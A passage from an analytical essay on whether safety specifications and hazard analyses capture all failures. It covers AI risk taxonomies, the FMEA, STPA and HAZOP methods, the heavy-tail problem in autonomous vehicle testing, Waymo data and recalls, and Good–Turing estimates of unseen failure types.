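| 4 | December 2025 | 74 |

The taxonomy soon proved incomplete. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the update to 65 frameworks added a subdomain for risks from interacting AI systems. Version 4 then added about 200 entries but no new subdomain. The count alone doesn't show whether the taxonomy now covers most of what people write about or its categories are broad enough to fit almost anything.

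The average framework mentions 8 of the domain taxonomy's 24 subdomains, and individual frameworks range from 1 to 20. Only two frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, and five mention risks from interactions between them. When the repository launched, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks; the most thorough one now misses 4 subdomains.

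Weidinger's 2022 list mentions 13 of the subdomains in use today. A developer who addressed every entry could have reported full coverage in 2022, but would have addressed at most 54% of the current subdomains.

### How "other" and broad categories make coverage easy

Anyone can make a taxonomy exhaustive by adding a category for everything else. "Flat battery" and "all other faults" together include every reason a car might not start, and writing that list takes no knowledge of cars. A specification can only give a very general rule for the second category, such as "call a mechanic". If the specification's author counts that category as covered, the coverage figure includes failures that nobody has described.

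The causal taxonomy has a residual category, "Other", for each of its three questions, and all three are much larger than the crash list's tiny one. "Other" holds 20% of entries on who causes the risk, 30% on intent and 25% on timing. On the first question, it combines risks whose cause is unclear with risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting. Coders had asked for separate categories for unclear causes and for causes other than people or AI, such as aliens, which one source mentioned, but the team later merged them to keep the scheme simple.

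The domain taxonomy has no "other" category, and 219 of the 1,725 entries, about one in eight, are not assigned to any category. Slattery and colleagues explain that these entries lacked the necessary detail or did not fit their definition of risk. Leaving them out may be reasonable, but it makes the remaining list look more complete. An "other" category would keep them visible, and if it collected many similar cases, the taxonomy's builder could see that a category was missing.

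Broad categories can hide the same problem. The subdomain "Lack of capability or robustness" includes failures in unfamiliar conditions, undetected bugs and design oversights, so almost any malfunction would fit. Measuring the same frameworks against both the 7 domains and the 24 subdomains clearly shows the effect of breadth.

| Framework | Domains mentioned | Subdomains mentioned |
|---|---|---|
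| NIST, the US standards agency (2024) | 100% | 42% |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | 86% | 54% |
| Stanley and Lettie (2024) | 71% | 25% |
| Chin (2025) | 57% | 21% |
| Average framework | 67% | 33% |

The broader categories double the average. They also change the ranking, since NIST's list covers more domains than Weidinger's but fewer subdomains. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how broad the categories are.

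Even a subdomain can be too broad. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their category for leaks of personal data to the repository's privacy subdomain, which also includes private facts that an AI system infers without anyone disclosing them. A developer could test only for leaks and still mark the whole subdomain as covered.

Their own taxonomy distinguishes more carefully between the ways leaks happen. A model may reveal data from a conversation, data it memorised in training, or data belonging to another customer. They have tests for the first two but not the third, and the taxonomy shows that gap. Results also vary within a single kind of leak. In published tests, an early GPT-4 model revealed email addresses from the conversation in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no examples of such a disclosure, 51% when it contained one, and 84% when it contained three.

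Finer categories reveal more, but they can also inflate a coverage figure. Suppose a specification covers nine of ten entries, or 90%. If its author splits one of those nine entries into five, it covers 13 of 14, or 93%, though no rule has changed. Weighting entries by how often each failure happens and how much harm it does would prevent this. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository has no such weights. They still recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and suggest that organisations can show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one.

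### When two people sort the same case

Coverage figures also depend on who sorts the entries. One person coded each entry in the repository, discussing some with the team, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way. They do report that two people deciding which articles to keep agreed on 21 of 23 randomly chosen articles (91%). But very few articles in the search were relevant, so two people who rejected nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Choosing among 24 subdomains leaves much more room for disagreement than deciding whether to keep an article.

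The coders building the taxonomies found it hard to decide what counted as the "cause" of a risk, so the team replaced the term. The domains also overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use, but the coder had to choose one.

Suppose two people sort the same 100 failures into categories and agree on 85, and the specification has rules for every category except one. Only the 15 disputed failures can count as covered for one person and uncovered for the other, so one might report 95% coverage and the other 80%. In general, the two figures can differ by at most the share of failures the sorters disagree on.

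The difference is often smaller, because some disputes are between two covered categories and others cancel out. Two people can report the same coverage while disagreeing about which failures the specification deals with. A developer who reports 95% coverage should also report how often independent sorters agreed and which categories they disagreed on.

### Do people notice what is missing?

Developers often ask experts to check a list for gaps. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people are bad at noticing these gaps. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The one in the study was for a car that will not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

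Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version without three of the named branches. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected if people noticed the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | – |
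| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The expected shares come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree. When branches were missing, the residual category grew by only 16% of the expected amount in one version and 28% in the other. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Splitting a branch in two made people think it more important, while adding detail to the tree had little effect.

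The simplest explanation is that people forget causes they aren't shown. In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, Hirt and Castellan (1988) proposed another explanation, that people stretch the remaining branches to include the missing causes. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. That person remembers the cause but would still miss that it needs its own category, and perhaps its own rule.

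Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed more generally that people judge a possibility to be more likely when a description spells out its parts than when it leaves them inside a broader category. This would explain why people gave "all other problems" too little probability and why a branch gained importance when the researchers split it.

The participants were estimating frequencies, so a safety reviewer whose job is to look for gaps may do better. But a reviewer who begins with the developer's list is in a similar position to someone shown the shortened tree. It would be safer to have reviewers write their own lists first and then compare them with the developer's.

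## Can hazard analysis find the failures that no list contains?

Reviewers who set the developer's list aside can use hazard analysis to identify failures themselves. The analyst asks the same few questions about each part of a system description, so the answers can include events that have never happened anywhere.

Three widely studied methods are FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), HAZOP (hazard and operability study) and STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis). According to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' association, FMEA goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. HAZOP followed in 1963, when three people at the chemical company ICI met over several months to analyse the design of a phenol plant. Leveson has been developing STPA since 2004, largely to deal with accidents in which no part breaks, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

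Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied two of these methods to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars. Radar, a camera and motion sensors detect an obstacle ahead. A collision controller estimates how likely a crash is and warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, it signals the brake controller, which calculates how hard to brake and commands the brakes, while another controller cuts the engine's torque. The driver can step in and brake harder than the system would, but stepping in switches the system off for that encounter.

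### FMEA on the brakes

An FMEA works upwards from the parts. The analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each one is for, and asks how it could fail to do that. Each answer is a failure mode, for which the analyst records a cause and an effect. Beer, who did the FMEA, listed 21 failure modes.

One of them concerns the brake system's switch from automatic to manual braking. The failure mode is that the manual brake does not activate. Beer gives the cause as a software defect in handling events or queues, and the effect as improper braking and a possible crash.

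The analyst then scores each failure mode from 1 to 5 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = severity × probability of occurrence × difficulty of detection

The manual brake failure scores 5 for severity because it could cause a crash. It scores 4 for probability because Beer put its likelihood at 10%, and 4 for detection because reviews and tests would catch the defect only 20–39% of the time. Its risk priority number is therefore 80 out of a possible 125, and two other failure modes tie with it at the top of the table. (The paper's general description of the detection scale runs in the opposite direction. On that reading, the same failure would score 40.)

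Engineers can use the numbers to decide what to test hardest, but the numbers are poor measures of risk. A likelihood of 10% scores 4 and a likelihood of 0.01% scores 1, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a fourfold one. Multiplying the scores can also put a severe failure at the bottom of the table. An attacker who impersonates one of the car's measuring devices scores 5 for severity but only 15 overall, and Sulaman and colleagues warn that this number is misleading. A specification with rules only for failure modes that score 20 or more would leave out this attack, as well as a faulty radar or camera, which scores 18.

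FMEA makes it easy to spot a component that nobody has considered, because the component has no row. Combinations of faults are harder to spot. Each row follows one failure to its effect, so two faults that are harmless alone but dangerous together may never share a row. Analysts often add a fault tree because it can show how causes combine.

### STPA on the same brakes

STPA works in the other direction, from the losses down. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) describes it in four steps.

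Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the collision avoidance system, a loss might be the death of someone in the car. Hazards would include the car being too close to an obstacle to stop in time and the car braking hard when the road ahead is clear.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram that shows which controllers command which parts of the system and what feedback they receive. Here, arrows run from the sensors to the collision controller, then to the brake controller, and then to the brakes. The diagram also includes the driver, because the driver receives warnings and can press the pedal.

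In the third step, the analysts ask of each command whether it would be dangerous if the controller (1) did not give it, (2) gave it wrongly or when it should not, (3) gave it too early, too late or out of order, or (4) stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Sulaman, who did the STPA, answered as follows for the brake controller's command to brake at a given pressure.

| The brake command is … | Result | Severity |
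|---|---|---|
| not given | Collision | Catastrophic |
| given incorrectly | Collision | Catastrophic |
| given too early | Braking without need | Moderate |
| given too late | Collision | Catastrophic |
| given out of order | Not applicable | – |
| stopped too soon | Not applicable | – |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command. For a missing brake command, Sulaman lists a failed component in the brake controller, a lost signal, and a missing collision assessment from the controller upstream. For needless braking, Sulaman gives the main cause as an "incomplete process model", where a process model is a controller's internal model of the thing it controls. If that model still contains an obstacle that has moved away, the controller may brake on an empty road even though every part is working.

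Sulaman applied the questions to 14 commands and signals and found 22 of what the paper calls hazards, almost the same number as Beer's failure modes.

The answers depend on the analyst as well as on the questions. Sulaman marked "stopped too soon" as not applicable to the brake command. That is reasonable if the command is a single message that the brakes carry out in full. But if the controller has to hold the command until the car stops, releasing it early could cause the collision the system is meant to prevent.

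The driver's reset signal raises a similar doubt. Sulaman rated every problem with it as negligible, reasoning that automatic braking would prevent a collision if everything else worked. But pressing the pedal switches automatic braking off, so a driver who brakes briefly and then eases off could be left without it. Neither analysis has an entry for that. Sulaman and colleagues report that neither method found any human error, and suggest that the system may not involve much human input.

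### HAZOP, and what each method goes through

In a HAZOP study, a team with a trained leader looks for ways a system could deviate from what its designers intended. The team goes through the design drawings section by section and combines properties such as flow or temperature with guide words such as "more", "less", "early", "late" or "reverse". For a pipe that should carry cold water to a condenser, "no flow" leads the team to ask what could stop the water, what would happen next, and what would prevent it. The team chooses its guide words before it starts and can add its own. It records causes, consequences and remedies in a table and assigns any problem it cannot solve immediately to one person.

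| Method | What analysts go through | What they ask | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Components | How could this fail? | Harm from parts that all work |
| STPA | Commands | When would this be unsafe? | Influences that nobody drew as a command or feedback |
| HAZOP | Sections of a design | How could this deviate from the intention? | Harm from the intention itself |

The last entry is based on Heikkilä and colleagues' point that HAZOP assumes a system working as intended does not cause accidents. It therefore offers little help when the intended design is itself unsafe. A HAZOP team examining the home lift with the five-inch gap could have asked what would happen if the gap were larger than intended, but the gap was already dangerous at the size shown in the drawings.

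Each method has a built-in check. An analyst can confirm that every component has a row, that every command has an answer to all four questions, or that the team has applied every guide word to every pipe. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2016) argues that any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness, and he finds it odd that people call completeness impossible. He is right about relative completeness, and it is worth having, but it is relative to a diagram or drawing that the analysts also made.

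For example, the diagram of the collision avoidance system has no box for tyres or road surface. Someone could work through every box and arrow without considering what happens when the system sends a correct brake command but the car is on ice. One row of Beer's FMEA does mention the surroundings, as something the collision estimate might fail to account for. Koopman and colleagues found that ice was one of the largest influences on the safe distance in RSS, so omitting it would be serious.

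Drawing the diagram can also expose gaps. Song (2012), in *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, analysed part of a nuclear shutdown system and marked several causes "to be decided" because the available documents did not describe the relevant parts. Song also concludes that STPA, like every other approach, cannot prove that all hazards and causes have been identified. Song adds that two people may draw different control structures because they understand the system differently.

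### Which method finds more?

STPA's supporters argue that it finds more kinds of failure than older methods because it covers software, people and interactions as well as broken parts. Sulaman and colleagues summarise two of the supporters' studies. For a Japanese unmanned cargo spacecraft, STPA found all the causes of loss that engineers had found with fault trees, as well as others in the software and the overall design. For a procedure that lets aircraft change height in places without radar, it produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

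Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison so far. Heikkilä and colleagues, who report this claim, point out that Leveson and Thomas give no references for it. Sulaman and colleagues note that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, made a more even comparison. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven, and each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups had two hours for each analysis and at the end wrote down the software safety requirements they had found.

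The researchers scored each method's effectiveness by dividing the number of requirements found with it by the total from all three methods. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as those that guard against missing inputs or wrong outputs, and counted how many types each method covered.

| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
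| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe STPA as 12% more effective than FMEA and 21% more effective than fault trees, but these are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, STPA's share was about a third larger than FMEA's and nearly twice that of fault trees. STPA took longer, but its share per minute was still about 10% higher than FMEA's. The STPA groups also used almost all of their two hours, so a longer session might have widened the gap.

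The scores are less informative about what the students missed. Before rounding, the three average shares add up to exactly 1. This would happen if the three lists had nothing in common, which is unlikely for analyses of the same system, or if the researchers added the lists together without removing duplicates. If they did not remove duplicates, the score would measure how much each group wrote compared with the others. Three groups that all found the same ten requirements would each score 33%, whether the system needed ten requirements or a thousand.

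The count of types may favour a method built around Leveson's ideas, because the researchers took some of their categories from Leveson's classification of control flaws. The 21 students also produced only nine group reports, three for each method.

Sulaman and colleagues found less difference between the methods. They concluded that FMEA and STPA gave similar results on the collision avoidance system, though each found hazards the other missed. In the text, they count 9 hazards that only STPA found, 8 that only FMEA found and 13 that both found, but their table of matches has 11, 8 and 11 respectively.

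Both versions add up to 30. The discrepancy probably arises because two of the STPA findings each match two FMEA rows, so 13 FMEA rows match only 11 STPA findings. The percentages elsewhere in the paper fit the table, so the table's counts are safer to use.

Even those counts depend on who does the matching. Sulaman's list includes incorrect input from object detection, which the table records as found only by STPA. Beer's list includes an erroneous radar and camera, which the table records as found only by FMEA. These look like the same problem, as do Sulaman's missing brake command and Beer's brake controller that fails to activate the brakes. Matching both pairs would raise the number of shared findings from 11 to 13 and leave each method with two fewer findings of its own. This matters to anyone using the overlap between two teams to estimate what both have missed.

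Six FMEA findings would still have no STPA counterpart, which is evidence against the claim that STPA always finds everything. But one person carried out each analysis, and Beer had far more practical experience than Sulaman, so the differences could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The study supports STPA more clearly on causes. Sulaman's STPA list contains many specific causes, such as delayed communication, while Beer's FMEA list often gives little more than "software defect". However, STPA has no step for ranking its findings.

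Heikkilä and colleagues also found broad agreement when they compared STPA with HAZOP on a planned port system in which driverless carriers move containers along roads they share with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams spent similar amounts of time and identified mostly similar scenarios, many about commands that arrive late or in the wrong order. The overlap is unsurprising because HAZOP's usual guide words closely resemble STPA's questions.

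Engineers had already done a thorough analysis of the computerised shutdown system at Darlington, a working nuclear station in Canada, using FMEA and fault trees. Song then applied a newer method, STPA, to one of the system's functions, which shuts down the reactor when power rises too high. A computer that reads the power level can give the shutdown command, and so can a watchdog, which acts if the computer stops sending regular signals.

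For each device, Song considered a shutdown command that fails to arrive and one that arrives without need. Song then moved up a level, to the operator who can disable the computer's response to high power, and considered when that command would be unsafe. Using STPA, Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes than the original FMEA had. But Song judged that the extra ones "were not significant", and other safety analyses at the plant had already taken them into account.

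Some comparisons don't count findings. Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, evaluated four methods on an automatic braking system using a model of how people come to accept and use technology. This may help a company choose a method its engineers will keep using, but it doesn't show which method misses the fewest failures.

None of the comparisons that count findings starts with a known full set of hazards. If STPA finds 22 hazards and FMEA finds 21, the system might contain 30 or 300. A higher count for one method is evidence that the other is incomplete, but not that the first is complete. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that experienced analysts could first compile a comprehensive list as a benchmark. That would improve on comparing two methods with each other, though the list would contain only the hazards those analysts had thought of.

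### What a real plant revealed

An alternative is to wait and see what goes wrong. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) followed a Danish chemical plant from the first drawings to start-up, using several methods in turn. Each stage showed what the earlier ones had missed.

Taylor and colleagues considered two measures of completeness: the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds, and the share of expected loss that those sources account for. An analysis that finds nine sources out of ten has found 90% of the sources, but if the one it missed is a release of boiling methanol, the other nine may account for very little of the expected loss. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that calculating either measure "begs the question", since it requires knowing all the risks already. They proposed checking an analysis against a second method,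 against accidents at similar plants, and against experience with the plant itself.

The unit separated methanol from another product in batches. The team began with a version of HAZOP that they thought should, in principle, identify every disturbance in the plant. The analysis took four people one day of meetings and about two days of work outside them, and it led to 12 design changes. The team thought later design work would have identified about half of these anyway.

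They then went through the operating instructions step by step. For each action, they asked what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, for too long, on the wrong object or not at all. More than 20 years later, analysts using STPA would ask similar questions about commands. Going through the instructions took three people three days and led to more than 20 further changes.

The HAZOP had missed these problems partly because the team did it before anyone had written the operating instructions. A batch plant also has no single normal state to deviate from. A valve that should be open in one step can be dangerous if it stays open into the next. The team would have considered a valve that fails open, but not one that was opened correctly and then failed to close.

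The team then went through a structured checklist based on roughly 2,000 accident reports, and in about 20 minutes found one more hazard that they had missed in both analyses. A catalogue of past failures was therefore useful even after two rounds of systematic analysis.

Checklists had helped during the HAZOP as well. When the team analysed an earlier version of the plant without a printed list of common causes, they recorded 9 potential disturbances in a set of vessels and pipes and made 2 changes. With the list, they recorded 19 in the equivalent equipment and made 12 changes. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since they had already analysed similar equipment, but the result suggests that a list can widen a search as well as narrow it. The people who judged the shortened fault tree for a car had only the list to work from, whereas this team used its list to prompt ideas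 as they worked methodically through the whole plant.

Testing and start-up brought 20 more problems to light. Taylor and colleagues considered several of them normal for a new plant, such as leaking flanges and a faulty controller. Others show more clearly what analysts working from drawings can miss:

- A drain on the steam jacket pointed at a neighbouring pipe, so opening it would have splashed the operator with hot water. The drawings did not show the layout in that much detail.
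- Someone had installed a mixing valve the wrong way round. Several engineers inspected it before anyone noticed, because it looked correct.
- A scale stopped the filling of a waste drum when its pointer passed 100 kg. Liquid left in the pipe carried the pointer on to 107 kg, and if the operator pressed the button again, the pointer was already past the sensor and nothing would stop the filling.
- The team had considered whether product could freeze and block the condenser, but had not thought it serious. The cooling water turned out to be colder than they expected, and blockages were more frequent.

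The most serious problem was that a single fault in the control electronics could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. This violated the project's main safety criterion, that no single failure should cause a release. The team had already found the problem, recorded it in general terms on an action sheet, and made some changes that reduced it. But the wording on the sheet was ambiguous, and nobody noticed that the solution was incomplete until the last days of testing.

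This hazard would probably have counted as covered in a coverage check, because it was on the list and had a response. Taylor and colleagues concluded that engineers should analyse a solution again after finding it, since a fix changes the system that the original analysis described.

### Do analysts usually miss half?

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that various studies have looked back after an incident to see whether the HAZOP had predicted it. According to the paper, such studies commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

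Their summary names none of these studies, so a reader can't tell how many plants the studies covered or what counted as important. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier review that the same three co-wrote, calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and states that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness. This general warning supports the concern but is not a source for the figure of one half.

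Studies of incidents are also likely to make hazard analysis look worse than it is, because engineers usually act on the scenarios analysts identify, which makes those scenarios less likely to happen. Suppose a plant has 100 important scenarios, each of which would cause one incident if nobody acted. Analysts identify 90 of them, and safeguards prevent 80 of the 90 resulting incidents. The plant then has 10 incidents from scenarios the analysts identified and 10 from scenarios they missed. An investigator would conclude that the analysis had predicted only half of the incidents, although it had identified 90% of the scenarios.

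The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a study of incidents omits missed scenarios that have not yet occurred. The worst scenarios at a chemical plant may be rare enough not to occur for decades. The figure of one half is therefore best read as a sign that experienced specialists expect large gaps, and using it to correct a coverage figure would be a mistake.

An independent second review can reveal some omissions before an accident happens. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) compares the results of actual HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with those of a separate "cold eyes" review. The paper starts from the observation that disaster investigations keep finding hazards that the original reviews had not recognised, while a box-ticking attitude to the reviews persists.

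The Danish work suggests that stating what an analysis covered and what it left out is more useful than reporting a single percentage. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. Taylor and colleagues did this for the distillation unit, stating, for instance, that they had not analysed incidents during repair or maintenance, or checked the strength of the vessels. A regulator who reads this can ask who did that work.

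### When part of the system has learned its behaviour

All three methods require someone who can describe what the system's parts are for and how they should behave, which is harder with machine learning. The difficulty begins with the collision avoidance system, even though Sulaman and colleagues chose to consider only a simple version of its object detection.

Suppose the camera's object detector is a model trained on millions of pictures of roads. An FMEA can list the detector as a component and "misses an object" as a failure mode. It can't easily break the detector down further, because the numbers inside a trained model have no individual functions for an analyst to list. Beer's row for the radar and camera gives the cause as a software defect or a failure of the detection devices. A trained detector could miss an overturned trailer because its training pictures contained nothing similar,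 even if its code had no defect and the camera had no fault.

HAZOP is hard to apply when a system's intended behavior isn't specified. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, the HAZOP standard calls for an accurate and complete representation of the design, and the team then looks for departures from it. Kroll and Berzins noted that a machine learning system often has no explicit specification to depart from. A team can still ask what would happen if the detector were late or detected too much, but for many unusual scenes nobody has decided what it should detect.

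STPA has an advantage here because an analyst can ask when a detection signal would be unsafe without knowing how the model produced it. The answer then goes in a single cell of the table, "Incorrect signal from object detection", which includes errors caused by a trailer on its side, a cyclist at dusk and a picture of a car on the back of a van. A developer could mark the cell as covered after adding a second sensor that helps with one of these but not the others. The developer needs test data and experience from the road to find out which scenes the cell should include.

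Even the list of commands may be open-ended for an AI agent that acts through software. If the agent can use only a fixed set of tools, analysts can examine them one at a time. For a tool that deletes files, they would ask what happens if the agent fails to delete a file it should, deletes the wrong one, deletes a file before its backup has finished, or stops halfway through a folder. If the agent can also write and run its own programs, the diagram has one arrow labelled "runs code", and the four questions about that arrow have unlimited possible answers. Developers can make the list finite again by restricting what the agent's programs may do, but the analysis is then valid only while the restriction works.

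## What do rare failures do to a coverage figure?

Some failures will have no rule, however carefully analysts work. A coverage figure shows what share of failures these are, but not how many types they include, and the number of types largely determines how much work is left.

Suppose a specification has correct rules for 95% of all failures, and the rest belong to five types that each make up 1% of the total. Developers who record 1,000 failures will see each of these types about ten times, and five new rules will bring coverage to 100%.

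Now suppose the 5% come from 50,000 types that each cause one failure in a million. A record of 1,000 failures will again include about 50 that no rule deals with, but almost certainly all of different types. Writing a rule for each type raises coverage from 95% to 95.005%. The developers would have to record about 700,000 failures to see half of the missing types.

In the second pattern, which engineers call a long tail or heavy tail, many rare types of failure together make up a sizeable share of failures.

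### The heavy tail ceiling

Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the critique of the RSS distance formula, applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He imagines a car that encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and asks what its developers gain from a billion miles of testing.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
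| Each type occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types met during testing | Practically all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Result of fixing every type met | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

The two cars are equally dangerous at the start, so developers who looked only at surprises per mile could not tell them apart. Koopman estimates that a billion miles of driving is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

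*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which summarises Koopman's position paper, warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a "drive/fail/fix" process, in which developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. They would reach a ceiling where driving more miles hardly helps. Koopman presented this as a possibility, and the slide that calls the real world heavy-tailed puts a question mark after the phrase.

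The arithmetic assumes that each fix deals with only one type of surprise. If each of the 50 new rules in the earlier example dealt with 1,000 similar types, they could cover all 50,000. Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. The position paper also calls for cars that can detect when they are facing a surprise, so that they could respond cautiously even without a specific rule for it.

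### What robotaxis have shown since

Driving data now exist on a scale that was hypothetical when Koopman wrote in 2018. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

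*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports an independent study with a similar result. Researchers at the insurer-funded institute examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

So a car can become as safe as a human driver before its developers have found most of the tail of rare failures. The results don't show that the tail is short, however, because the same crash rate could come from five types of crash or 50,000. Waymo's comparison also uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it doesn't cover freeway driving.

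In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants, who advise a car when it cannot determine what to do. Koopman regards this as an unspoken admission that the companies cannot train a car for every rare event. The low crash rate is therefore the result of cars and people working together. It depends on the car detecting when it needs help, but machine learning systems tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations.

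A fix may also fail, as recent recalls suggest. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars whose software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars then entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November that year, and three more times on 9 November. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. California banned the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Its interim remedy is to keep them off freeways.

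Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled cars in December 2025 because they could drive past a bus that was showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US regulator found that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating the software. The count alone doesn't prove that the update failed, because a growing fleet can have more incidents even if each car has fewer per mile.

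Closed lanes and school buses are far more common than Koopman's one-in-100-billion-mile surprises, so these recalls suggest that a familiar category can contain many rare variations. Cones, a sign at the ramp or police driving slowly across the road can each close a lane, and a car that has learned to handle one may fail at another. Koopman offers a second explanation, which he labels as speculation. Some developers train a single model to do everything from reading the sensors to steering, and once it has learned an unwanted behavior, they may struggle to find training data that will remove it.

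### Estimating the chance that the next failure is new

Developers can use their own records to estimate how much of the tail they have not seen. The Good–Turing estimate takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it as wartime codebreakers. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next failure will be of a type that nobody has yet recorded:

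missing mass ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of failures seen

If a record of 1,000 incidents contains 120 types that have each occurred once, the estimate is 120 / 1,000, or 12%.

This works because, if incidents arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, the next incident is no different from one removed at random from the record. Of the 1,000 incidents in the record, 120 are the only example of their type, so there is a 12% chance that the type of an incident removed at random doesn't appear among the other 999. The next incident therefore also has about a 12% chance of being a new type.

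A specification with a correct rule for every incident type in this record would cover 100% of the catalogue, yet about one in eight of the next incidents would be of a type not in the catalogue. The existing rules might handle some of those incidents, but nobody would have checked whether they do.

The estimate also distinguishes the two situations at the start of this section. If five types each cause 1% of failures, a record of 1,000 failures will contain several examples of each, so they will add nothing to the estimated missing mass. If the same 5% is spread over 50,000 types, about 50 of them will appear exactly once in the record, and the estimate will be about 5%.

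The reasoning depends on three conditions. The first is that incidents are independent. If an attacker published a trick that 1,000 people copied, or a power cut confused 1,000 robotaxis at once, the record would double to 2,000 incidents, still with about 120 types seen once. The estimate would fall from 12% to 6%, although nobody had learned anything about the failures still missing. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) raise the same concern about a more hopeful safety argument, that developers can watch for near misses and respond before a similar case causes harm. Developers who argue this would have to allow for one event triggering many edge cases together.

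The source of incidents must also stay the same. New software removes some failures and introduces others, so a record from the old version is weak evidence about the new one. New users make requests that earlier users never made, and a robotaxi service that expands from Phoenix to a northern city encounters snow. Attackers violate this condition the most because they search for failures that the developer has not dealt with, so an estimate of 12% from ordinary use does not limit how often they succeed.

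Finally, analysts must sort every incident by the same rule. The estimate drops to zero if they put all 120 single incidents into "other", and rises to 100% if they treat every incident as its own type. New software can force a change of rule, for instance when an AI system becomes able to send emails and analysts split "wrong output" into several types. New users and attackers can also force a change by using a system in ways that the old categories do not describe.

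Broad categories fixed in advance make the estimate useless. The US crash list divides nearly six million crashes among 37 scenarios, so probably none of them occurred only once, and the formula would put the missing mass at zero. That zero would mean only that analysts can fit the next crash into one of the 37 scenarios, including "other". A further problem with AI incident databases is that they contain only the failures somebody reported.

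### Good–Turing in software testing

Software testing comes closer to meeting these conditions, because a computer can generate test inputs by a fixed rule and run them all on the same version of a program. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist, proposed in *STADS* (2018) that testers borrow the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. A species here can be any kind of program behaviour that testers choose to distinguish, such as running a particular part of the code. Testers sample these species with a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs.

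Suppose a fuzzer has run ten million inputs without exposing an error, and five species have each appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new species is five in ten million, or one in two million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because the first error would itself be a new species.

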